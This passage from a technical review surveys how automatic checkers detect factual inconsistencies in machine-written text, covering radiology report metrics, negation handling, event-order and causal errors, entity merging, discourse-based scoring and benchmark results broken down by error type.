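Researchers usually judge these scores by how well they agree with the number of errors radiologists find. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes an early comparison by Yu and colleagues in which RadGraph F1 was more reliable than the older measures BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and CheXbert F1, which compares 14 common findings. Yu and colleagues then combined RadGraph F1 with other scores in a new measure, RadCliQ, which agreed with the radiologists even more closely.

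Later comparisons are less favourable. *GREEN* (2024) calls RadGraph F1's correlation with radiologists low. *RadEval* (2025) found no statistically significant relation between RadGraph F1 and the total number of clinically significant errors. Higher CheXbert F1 scores were associated with more errors.

*RadRef* (2026) identifies a flaw in comparisons that pool reports about different patients. A score can seem accurate partly because it follows the length of the report or the difficulty of the case. In ReXVal, a collection of 200 candidate reports on 50 chest X-rays with radiologists' error counts, length alone had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the error count.

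This affects how impressive the earlier results look. On the same collection, *ReFINE* (2024) reported rank correlations of 0.75 for its own score, 0.64 for GREEN, 0.63 for RadCliQ and 0.35 for BLEU. All but BLEU's are higher than the correlation for length, but GREEN's and RadCliQ's exceed it by less than 0.1.

*RadRef* avoids the problem by comparing only reports on the same X-ray. The table shows how often the better report, according to the radiologists' counts, also got the higher score. Guessing would give 50 percent.

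| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 59.3% |

Only the column for false findings is relevant to factual consistency, since omissions don't count as inconsistencies. In that column, RadGraph F1 does better than chance but still ranks about one pair in three wrongly. This error rate doesn't show how well the labels for absence work, because false findings include both a wrongly affirmed pneumothorax and a fracture that the radiologist's report never mentions.

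Newer measures evaluate reports differently. GREEN uses a language model to find and explain clinically significant errors, so it can treat an invented pneumothorax as worse than the omission of the word "small". It was the most reliable single measure in the *RadEval* comparison. *RadSEM* (2026) compares the reports one finding at a time, and *RadRef* scores a report without needing a radiologist's version for comparison.

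*RadSEM* also questions the use of error counts as a standard, because they depend on how the annotators divide a report into findings and add up the errors. It recommends additional tests with controlled changes in meaning and a ranking fixed in advance. The three short reports above show why such tests are useful. A radiologist would rank the report with the invented pneumothorax below the one missing "small", but RadGraph F1 does the reverse.

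### Whether the judge understands the negation

When the negation survives extraction, the judge still has to interpret it correctly. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tests this with a dataset called NegHalu. To build it, the researchers took existing collections of faithful and hallucinated texts and had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into each text so that its label should flip. For example, a true statement about the football club Bayern Munich became false, and a false one about the actor Michael Sheen became true.

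Seo and colleagues then checked every change with three runs of GPT-4o and kept only those that all three approved. This reduced 6,257 pairs of original and negated text to 1,950, which they also inspected by hand.

Four small open models had to decide whether each text contained a hallucination. The table shows their accuracy before and after negation on three of the tasks. Half of the texts in these tasks are faithful, so guessing gives 0.50.

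| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 → 0.55 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 0.66 → 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 → 0.28 | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.56 → 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B was the best model on affirmative text but did little better than guessing when the text contained a "not". Negation barely lowered Llama-2-7B's performance on questions and summaries, but only because that performance was already close to chance.

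Mistral-7B called nearly every text with a negation a hallucination. Across the three tasks, it correctly classified 578 of 600 hallucinated texts with a negation, but only 39 of 600 faithful ones. A checker with this bias would catch the error in "The court did not dismiss the case" only because it flags nearly all negations. It would also flag correct denials, which would make it useless for radiology reports. Llama-3-8B was less extreme, correctly classifying 422 of the hallucinated texts and 186 of the faithful ones.

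But some of this bias may come from the labels. Flipping a label is correct only if the original hallucination contradicts the source. If the source doesn't settle a claim, it doesn't support the denial either. For example, the source about Marlow Labs supports neither "Teska employs 400 people" nor "Teska does not employ 400 people". The instructions to GPT-4o also required the negated text to agree with real-world facts, which is a different test from agreement with the source. A strict judge could therefore be right to reject some of the texts that NegHalu labels as faithful.

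Seo and colleagues tried several remedies. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the three tasks after negation was 0.51 with two worked examples in the prompt, with four examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.53 when it reasoned step by step, which is still close to guessing. Editing Llama-3-8B's stored knowledge brought small gains on negated text and some losses on affirmative text.

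They also replaced a few of the explicit negations with expressions such as "fails to", "doubt" and "impossible". Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.45 on questions but rose by 5 to 7 points on dialogue and summaries. These changes in accuracy are hard to interpret. If the new expressions each replaced 5 percent of the examples, as described, they affected about 40 of the 400 questions. A ten-point fall would then mean that the model judged all 40 correctly before and all 40 wrongly afterwards, unless its other answers also changed.

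Seo and colleagues tested models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. The results are a reason for caution about checkers that use a small model to save computation, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

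## Errors in how statements are connected

An output can report every event correctly and still connect them wrongly. The table gives one example for each type of connection, using the source about Marlow Labs.

| Connection | Output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | "Teska faced a lawsuit in 2019. Its founder resigned after the dismissal." | "Its founder" means Teska's founder, but Finch founded Marlow Labs. |
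| Time order | "Finch resigned, and the court then dismissed the case." | The dismissal came first. |
| Cause | "The court dismissed the case because Finch had resigned." | The source gives no reason for the dismissal, and the resignation came later. |
| Contrast | "The court dismissed the case, but Finch resigned." | "But" suggests that the dismissal was a reason for Finch to stay. |
| Condition | "Finch would have stayed if the case had gone to trial." | Nothing in the source supports a claim about what Finch would have done. |

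Splitting a sentence into parts can lose the connection between them. A checker that verifies only the parts accepts the invented cause, because the source supports both the dismissal and the resignation. The sentence with "but" is a borderline case that even a strict checker might reasonably accept, since both of its parts are true and only the suggested contrast lacks support.

An extractor that ignores a condition can add a claim that the text doesn't make. "Finch will resign if the court dismisses the case" entails neither that she will resign nor that the court will dismiss the case, so an extractor that takes "Finch will resign" from it has added a claim. This can cause a false alarm when it happens in the output, or make an output that wrongly leaves out the condition seem supported when it happens in the source.

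### Why reordering leaves the score unchanged

Many of the checkers described so far verify each unit separately and average the verdicts. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the units of an output and s the source, and let v(u, s) be 1 if the source supports a unit and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

> S = (v(u₁, s) + v(u₂, s) + … + v(uₙ, s)) / n

Reordering the units only reorders the terms of the sum, so S stays the same. The same is true if the score is the lowest verdict or the harmonic mean, since neither depends on order. This is a special case of the earlier argument that outputs with the same units must get the same verdict. If an output tells the story of Marlow Labs backwards, from Finch's resignation to the founding, each of its four events still has support, so the score is still 1.0.

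Dates can reveal a wrong order. For example, "Finch resigned in 2020" is wrong by itself, because she resigned after the dismissal in 2021. When an output leaves out the dates, a checker needs units that state the order, such as "the dismissal came before the resignation". A text with n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, or 6 for four events and 190 for twenty. If the events form a single sequence, checking the n − 1 pairs of consecutive events is enough.

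### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measures how well existing checkers detect such errors. Its benchmark, MontageLie, consists of misleading stories made from true events. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version puts Amy's outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

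They made each false story in four steps:

1. They took a summary that a person had written of a television episode or a literary text.
2. GPT-4o mini listed the events of the summary in chronological order.
3. A program shuffled the list by a chosen degree.
4. GPT-4o mini wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time. Its instructions stated that each new event happened after the events already in the story, and told it not to add phrases such as "next".

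The degree of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order:

> D = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For the four events about Marlow Labs, swapping the last two puts one pair out of six in the wrong order, so D is 0.17. Telling the whole story backwards gives a D of 1. The benchmark has four levels: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). A low D makes detection harder because most of the story is still in the right order.

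MontageLie has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source, the correct summary, four false versions (one at each level), and a paraphrase of each of these five summaries. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries 259. Reviewers read 200 of the false versions and found that, at every level, at least 96 percent differed in meaning from the correct summary and at least 98 percent kept the events unchanged.

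The table shows how well several methods distinguished correct summaries from false ones. The figures are AUROC scores multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (short claims) | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 54.6 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| AlignScore (sentences) | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
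| Llama 3.3 70B (whole text) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (whole text) | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (whole text) | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |

FActScore does no better than chance, as expected from the reordering argument. ROUGE-2 and AlignScore, a trained model that scores one sentence at a time, do slightly better. But their scores hardly change with the degree of shuffling, so they are probably not detecting the wrong order. People wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4o mini wrote the false ones, so differences in wording may explain their small advantage.

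The three models that read the whole text seem to respond to order, because their scores fall as the shuffling gets milder, but the test may underestimate them. They had to give a rating from 1 to 5 according to whether the source entails the statements in the summary, and the prompt included nothing about order or cause. They also had to answer with the number alone, which left no room to reason step by step.

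### The order of telling and the order of events

Writers often tell events out of order, so a checker that compared only the order of mention would raise many false alarms. "Finch resigned after the court dismissed the case" is correct, even though it mentions the resignation first. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a set of 360 passages, 23.9 percent of the event pairs in which one event came before the other were told in reverse.

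The paraphrases in MontageLie address this objection. GPT-4o mini retold each correct and each false summary with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback. Each paraphrase keeps the label of its original, so a correct story that begins at the end and goes back still counts as correct. The reviewers judged that at least 98 percent of the paraphrases they read kept the meaning. A checker therefore can't do well on the benchmark just by comparing the order in which two texts mention events.

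Zheng and colleagues found that most methods scored the paraphrases about the same as the original summaries, and concluded that existing checkers are robust to changes in narration. FActScore is robust to flashbacks simply because it ignores order. A good checker has to accept flashbacks but reject a false order of events, and even GPT-4o mini often failed to do both.

A harder objection to answer is that many of the false stories probably don't state the order of events explicitly, because the instructions discouraged linking phrases. Most readers of "Finch resigned. The court dismissed the case." would assume that the resignation came first, so the text contradicts the source if entailment depends on what a reader would conclude. A checker that goes by the literal content could still accept it, and this difference in standards may explain some of the low scores. The human review doesn't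 settle this, because the reviewers compared the false stories with the correct summaries and not with the sources.

### Adding event order to the score

Zheng and colleagues also propose a measure, DoveScore, that includes the order of events. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the output into event facts, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
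2. The model checks each fact against the source. This gives the share of event facts that are correct, E, and the share of descriptive facts that are correct, F.
3. The model sorts the correct events twice, once into the order they have in the source and once into the order they have in the output. The order score is O = 1 − D, where D is the degree of shuffling between the two lists.

If α is the share of all facts that are event facts, then

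> DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × F

Suppose an output reports the four events about Marlow Labs but says the resignation came before the dismissal. All the facts are events and all are correct, so α and E are 1. One pair of six is in the wrong order, so the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, compared with 1.0 for a plain average. If the output reverses the order in which all four events happened, the score is 0. A flashback shouldn't lower the score, because the model sorts events by when they happened rather than the order in which the text mentions them. The prompt for this step includes an example with "Earlier in the morning, she had replied to a message".

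With GPT-4o mini as the model for all three steps, DoveScore averaged 65.3 on MontageLie, 14.8 points above FActScore with the same model and 8.6 above AlignScore. But it was only 1.0 point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, and at the extreme level it was slightly worse (57.9 against 58.6). Taking order into account helps a checker that splits the text, but these results don't show that splitting and sorting works better than reading the text whole.

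Sorting also requires the events to form a single sequence. In the passages with 23.9 percent reversed pairs, annotators labelled every pair of events with one of 13 relations in time. In about 21 percent of pairs, neither event was simply before or after the other, for example because they overlapped or one happened during the other. If the model sorts such a pair differently for the source and the output, a correct text gets a lower score.

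DoveScore doesn't check causes either. "Finch resigned because the court had dismissed the case" has the right order but an invented cause. If the model splits the sentence into the two events, the score is 1.0.

### Newer tests of event order

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its score on MontageLie is a poor guide to current models. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.4 mini for a related task. Its detector searches Wikipedia for evidence about each event in a news article instead of receiving a source. The team made 30,706 articles from real events: 9,925 with a false order, 10,390 in the right order and 10,391 with correct flashbacks. One article with a false order places the 1868 opening of a post office in Ebor after its 1869 closure and 1910 reopening.

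GPT-5.4 mini lists the events in the article, infers the order the article gives them, and assesses the evidence for each. The detector then works out the real order from dates in the evidence, and a trained classifier compares the two orders. The detector classified 89.2 percent of the articles correctly, compared with 81.9 percent for the best of twelve other detectors.

Two details make this result less impressive. The runner-up uses only the text of the article, so the false articles must contain clues that can be found without evidence. For example, if a post office reopens before it first opens, a reader can suspect an error without doing any research. And when Wang and colleagues trained their detector only on ordinary fake news, its accuracy on these articles fell to 69.7 percent. About 68 percent of the articles are true, so calling every article true would do almost as well.

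*LongNovel* (2026) includes errors of time and cause among its eight types of error in summaries of novels, with sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. It evaluates models including GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and describes the test as challenging for current models. The test also covers wrong names and numbers, so its overall difficulty doesn't show how well these models detect events in the wrong order.

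### True facts merged into one false biography

Splitting a text into separate statements can also lose track of whom a statement is about. To check "Its founder resigned after the dismissal" alone, a program has to replace "its founder" with an explicit reference. Writing "Teska's founder" keeps the error, so the judge can find it. But if the program looks for the founder mentioned in the source and writes "Finch", it corrects the error before the check, which then misses it.

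Full names can be ambiguous too. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had language models use retrieved Wikipedia passages to write biographies for names that several people share. Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man from American football. FActScore gave the biography 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each claim for one Dick Hanley or the other.

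Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then links each group to the one Wikipedia page that fits it best, and checks the claims in the group against that page only. If A is the set of claims, A₁, A₂, … are the groups and Cᵢ is the page for group Aᵢ, the score is

> (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ (number of claims in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports)

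If the two dates were the only claims about Dick Hanley, whichever page the measure used would support only one of them, so the score would be 50 percent.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

D-FActScore reverses the FActScore ranking of the two smaller models, Llama and Tulu. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which earned it a high FActScore, but it was worse than Tulu at keeping facts about different people separate. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT replaced the annotators, the ranking by D-FActScore stayed the same, but the scores were 4 to 8 points higher because the automatic version missed some of the merged facts. The automatic version also needs a separate page for each person, which a collection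 of news articles or company documents may not provide.

### Adding context to claims

Another remedy is to write enough context into each claim that it can stand alone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A document about somebody else with that name could support a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but many documents about her don't mention them, so a checker might reject a correct claim.

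They therefore require a claim to keep its original meaning when read on its own, and among the versions that do, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. They call such claims molecular facts. To write one, GPT-4 Turbo first checks whether the name is ambiguous and identifies the kind of detail that would resolve the ambiguity, such as a profession or a year of birth. It then adds that detail from the text.

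They tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the document about the right person. The table compares molecular facts with unchanged short claims, a simple prompt to add context, and a more cautious prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checker.

| Claims | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average length |
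|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |

Every method of adding context helped, but even with molecular facts the checker wrongly judged about 61 percent of the unsupported claims. The simple prompt was the most accurate overall. The argument for molecular facts depends on a review of only 25 claims. In that review, 24 percent of the molecular facts contained unnecessary detail, compared with 56 percent for the simple prompt. SAFE added no unnecessary detail but left 76 percent of the claims ambiguous.

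Unnecessary detail makes errors harder to locate. If a program rewrites the claim "The album was released in 2018" as "The compilation album 'Blackpink in Your Area' was released in 2018", and the source doesn't support "compilation", the checker rejects the claim even though its date is correct. To estimate how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett added context to claims from ChatGPT's answers and had a language model write evidence that left out one of the added details. After a manual review, they concluded that unnecessary detail could cause such a rejection for 1.7 percent of claims with the SAFE prompt and 9.6 percent with the simple prompt. They didn't run this experiment on molecular facts.

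An answer with 15 independent claims has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one such case at the lower rate and a 78 percent chance at the higher rate.

### Invented causes and graphs of triples

Adding context to a claim identifies the people in it but doesn't check how one claim relates to another. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, and Chiang and Lee's measure doesn't test whether the second explains the first.

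Real errors of this kind are usually more plausible. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing source texts that place two related events side by side without any causal words, so that a summariser is likely to write that one led to the other. Our source has the same form where Finch resigns after the dismissal.

One method tries to preserve the connections between facts by linking a text's triples into a graph. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* illustrates why these connections matter with the sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." The sentence yields the triples (Einstein, proposal, theory of relativity) and (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize). Both triples are true, but the sentence is false because Einstein won the prize for his work on the photoelectric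 effect.

The method, called GCA, makes each entity a node and each relation an edge. A neural network then repeatedly updates each node's embedding by mixing in its neighbours' embeddings, with separate weights for each type of relation. The embedding of "Einstein" therefore depends partly on the other entities in the text. GCA uses these embeddings to compare the text with other answers, as described earlier. It also uses a language model to reconstruct parts of each triple.

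Removing the graph network lowered accuracy from 83.2 to 73.1 percent on one set of biographies and from 68.3 to 66.7 percent on another set of articles. GCA detected 86.3 percent of the texts chosen because their triples were true but wrongly connected, while the best other method detected 68.2 percent. However, all of these texts were faulty, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

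The graph can't show a connection that the triples leave out. "Einstein proposed the theory of relativity and received the Nobel Prize" is true, but it can yield the same two triples, and so the same graph, as the false sentence, which says he received the prize for the theory. GCA may still flag the false sentence because other answers mention the photoelectric effect near the prize, but then it would flag the true sentence too. To distinguish the two sentences, the extractor would have to record the "for" as a relation between the two facts.

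### Using discourse structure

*Rhetorical Structure Theory*, from linguistics, describes the relations between statements by dividing a text into short units, roughly clauses, and joining them into a tree. Each link in the tree has a label such as "contrast" or "condition", and one side of the link is usually more central to the text than the other.

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, used these trees to study errors in 3,138 sentences from long summaries of scientific papers and government reports. They found that sentences with errors tended to be less central in the tree. They also report that errors are more common in complex sentences. This is clear for coreference errors, none of which occurred in a sentence with only one unit. But 23 percent of the sentences with discourse link errors had only one unit, the same share as among correct sentences.

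Their method, StructScore, uses the trees in two ways. It divides a long source at the boundaries of large branches instead of after a fixed number of words, so that related passages stay together. It also adjusts the score that an entailment model gives each sentence of the summary. If s is this score, x is how central the sentence is, x̄ is the average of x over the summary and h is the height of the sentence's own branch, the adjusted score is

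> s* = s^((1 + x̄ − x) × (1 + h))

Because s lies between 0 and 1, a larger exponent lowers it. If a sentence has a score of 0.8 and is 0.2 less central than average, its score drops to 0.77 if it has a single unit (h = 0), and to 0.45 if its branch has a height of 2. The method thus lowers scores more for complex and less central sentences.

The results vary with the type of text. The table gives AUROC scores, multiplied by 100, for MiniCheck applied to each sentence, with and without the two changes.

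| Summaries of | MiniCheck | With StructScore |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| Government reports | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Legal opinions | 61.1 | 72.6 |
| Groups of news articles | 57.7 | 38.5 |

With AlignScore as the entailment model, the same changes lowered the result for legal opinions from 73.5 to 59.8. The loss came from how StructScore divided the source, since adjusting the sentence scores alone raised the result to 76.6.

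StructScore predicts where errors are likely but doesn't check the connections between statements. It ignores the labels in the tree, as Zhong and Litman acknowledge. If an output changes "Finch resigned after the court dismissed the case" to "Finch resigned because the court dismissed the case", only the entailment model can detect the invented cause. A direct check would have to find the causal link in the output and look for a matching link in the source.

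## How well the checks do on each type of error

Most tests of consistency checkers report one score for all errors. A checker that finds every wrong name but no invented causes can score the same as one that does the reverse. A few studies run several checkers on the same texts and give results by type of error. Some use errors that models made and others use errors that people or programs inserted, and this choice affects the results.

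### Human labels for 2,250 summaries

Pagnoni and colleagues, who defined the seven categories of error, collected summaries that five models wrote of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and four models wrote of 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences in the context of its whole summary. Each worker decided whether the article supported the sentence and, if it didn't, chose one or more categories of error. The study used the majority verdict.

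Workers had to score above 85 percent on an entrance test. The researchers also added altered sentences to the end of some summaries and blocked anyone who got fewer than half of them right. The workers' agreement with one another on whether a sentence was supported had a kappa of 0.58. Agreement between their majority verdict and an expert who labelled 20 of the summaries was much higher, at 0.86.

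Workers agreed less on the category of an error. Even for sentences that all three workers rejected, the kappa was only 0.39. When two workers chose a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error in about 70 percent of cases. A worker who has just read the article knows whom "she" refers to and can easily overlook that the summary never names her. Workers also often disagreed on whether a wrong predicate was a predicate error or information from outside the article. Results for a single category are therefore less reliable than results for all errors together.

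### How closely the checkers matched the labels

At least one sentence was wrong in 43 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and in 92 percent of the XSum ones. This gap can make a checker look better than it is. A program that gave all XSum summaries lower scores than the CNN/DailyMail ones would correlate with the human verdicts without detecting any errors. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used *partial correlations*. They subtracted from each score the value expected from the model and the collection alone, did the same with the human verdicts, and correlated the remainders.

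The triple checker in this comparison extracts triples by open information extraction and replaces pronouns with names. It treats two triples as equivalent if the embeddings of their subjects, relations and objects each have a cosine similarity above 0.6. FEQA and QAGS generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the article, and compare the answers. FactCC, from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier trained on sentences with swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or with added or removed negations.

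| Method | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Dependency arcs | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L (shared sequence of words) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Triples | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All the correlations are low. The triple checker did slightly better than ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail, but its scores had no linear relation with the human verdicts on XSum. Its rank correlation there was −0.45, which would mean it tended to give worse summaries higher scores. But that figure may be an artefact. Most XSum summaries are a single faulty sentence, so many of them share the lowest human score, and small differences between the models' averages can then determine how the models rank.

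Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the poor results on XSum to its many errors that involve information from outside the article. Paraphrase probably also hurts the triple checker, because XSum summaries reuse little of the article's wording.

### Leaving out one group of errors at a time

To find out which errors each checker responds to, Pagnoni and colleagues sorted the categories into three groups:

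- errors within a statement (predicate, entity and circumstance)
- errors between statements (coreference and discourse links)
- statements that nobody can verify (outside information and broken grammar)

They then recalculated each correlation with one group of errors left out. A drop in a checker's correlation means its scores reflected those errors, and a rise means it handled them badly.

The triple checker's correlation depended most on errors within a statement. This is some evidence against the claim that triples miss predicates, which they record and the checker compares, but it doesn't show how many wrong predicates the checker found. The group combines three categories, and entity errors were far more common than predicate errors, occurring in about 36 percent of faulty summaries compared with 10 percent. The result could therefore come almost entirely from wrong names and swapped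 roles. The similarity threshold of 0.6 is also loose enough that "approved" might match "rejected".

Leaving out the errors between statements raised the correlation of both question-based checkers. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that these checkers learned from questions about entities. If an output states that the court dismissed the case because Finch had resigned, and the cause is invented, "Who resigned?" and "What did the court dismiss?" still have the same answers in the output and the source, so questions about names don't reveal the error.

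Goyal and Durrett's dependency arcs did best on this group. An arc can link "resigned" to "dismissed" directly, so the model checks the connection as well as the two events. But coreference errors outnumbered link errors by about three to one, so the result is better evidence of how the model handles pronouns than of how it handles causes or order in time. The model was also handicapped by a limit of 128 tokens for the article and summary together, which cuts off most of a long CNN/DailyMail article.

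Although FactCC's training included swapped pronouns, its correlation hardly depended on errors between statements. Artificial swaps, such as "his wife" to "your wife", are evidently too unlike the pronoun errors that models make.

### One planted error per summary

A machine-written summary may contain several errors, which makes it hard to tell which one a checker detected. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by pairing each faulty summary with a version that differs from it by a single small edit. Crowd workers made the edits to human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries, for example changing "homegrown" to "foreign" in a summary about two football clubs that want more homegrown players. For 693 pairs, the workers had to introduce a particular type of error, and for another 196 they could change whatever they liked.

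The table gives AUROC scores, multiplied by 100, for the 693 pairs. QAFactEval and Q² are question-based checkers. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the article, and extrinsic errors add material that isn't in it.

| Type of error | Pairs | QAFactEval | Q² | Dependency arcs | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | 116 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 50.1 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 76 | 73.5 | 59.6 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
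| Entity, intrinsic | 128 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 62.9 |
| Entity, extrinsic | 115 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 57.0 |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 82 | 71.3 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | 78 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Coreference | 98 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 60.8 | 58.0 |

All four checkers found wrong entities more easily than wrong predicates. FactCC scored 50 to 51 on predicates, which is about chance. QAFactEval was the best checker on every type except coreference, where it scored 20 points lower than it did on extrinsic entities, and lower than the arc model. These results agree with those on model-made errors, although *BUMP* has no category for discourse links and so can't confirm the results on causes and time.

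Neither a plain name look-up nor a triple checker was tested. A look-up can find only names that the article lacks, so going by the table, it could catch at most the 115 extrinsic entity errors, or 17 percent of the 693 errors. The true figure would be lower, because "foreign" counts as an entity error here but isn't a name. If the look-up also covered dates and places, it could catch at most another 78 errors, the extrinsic circumstance errors, for a total of 28 percent.

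Some of the errors that workers chose freely were much harder to detect than the assigned ones. In a summary about the footballer Jordan Henderson, a worker with an assigned error changed "urged" to "discouraged", and all twelve measures in the study gave the altered version a lower score. Another worker, free to choose the error, changed "has signed" a new contract to "is considering signing" it, and only eight measures gave that version a lower score. The second edit keeps the participants and most of the wording but presents the signing as a possibility instead of a fact.

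Ma and colleagues also calculated how often each measure gives a faulty summary a lower score than its nearly identical correct version. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, did so for 92 percent of the 693 pairs. Its AUROC was only 60, because its scores for correct and faulty summaries of different articles overlap heavily. In practice, a checker gets one output with no corrected version to compare it with, so the AUROC is the better guide.

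### Antonyms, numbers and names

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, used a program instead of crowd workers to plant errors. They first examined 140 mistakes by FactCC. About 12 percent involved a changed verb, adjective or noun. In one example, a Japanese court halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, but the summary stated that it "orders to restart" them. They then wrote rules that replace words with their opposites, change numbers and dates, or swap names.

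The table gives the accuracy of six checkers on sentences copied from news articles, before and after these changes. The three entailment models share their training data but start from different language models.

| Checker | Unchanged | Antonyms | Numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (BERT) | 76% | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Entailment (RoBERTa) | 93% | 12% | 23% | 32% |
| Entailment (ELECTRA) | 80% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
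| Dependency arcs | 67% | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| FEQA | 81% | 28% | 39% | 46% |
| FactCC | 73% | 35% | 62% | 83% |

Every sentence in the antonym column is wrong, so its figures are detection rates. Even the best checkers missed about two thirds of these errors. The RoBERTa model accepted nearly all the unchanged sentences and 88 percent of those with an antonym, probably because an altered copy still shares almost every word with the article. The columns for numbers and names include some harmless edits, such as shortening "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah", so their figures are not pure detection rates.

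FactCC is more accurate on the types of error it was trained on. Its training data included swapped names and numbers but not antonyms, and its accuracy falls from 83 percent on names to 35 percent on antonyms.

### Why negation looked easy

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) presents *SummEdits*, a benchmark with separate results for antonyms and negations. For each summary, an annotator first confirmed that it was consistent with its document. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator labelled each one consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Dropping the borderline cases left 6,348 summaries from ten fields, including news, US bills, sales calls and Shakespeare's plays. The table gives balanced accuracy by type of edit.

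| Checker | Changed entity or phrase | Antonym | Invented fact | Inserted negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency arcs | 52.0 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| QAFactEval | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Average of 13 checkers | 61.4 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 69.7 |

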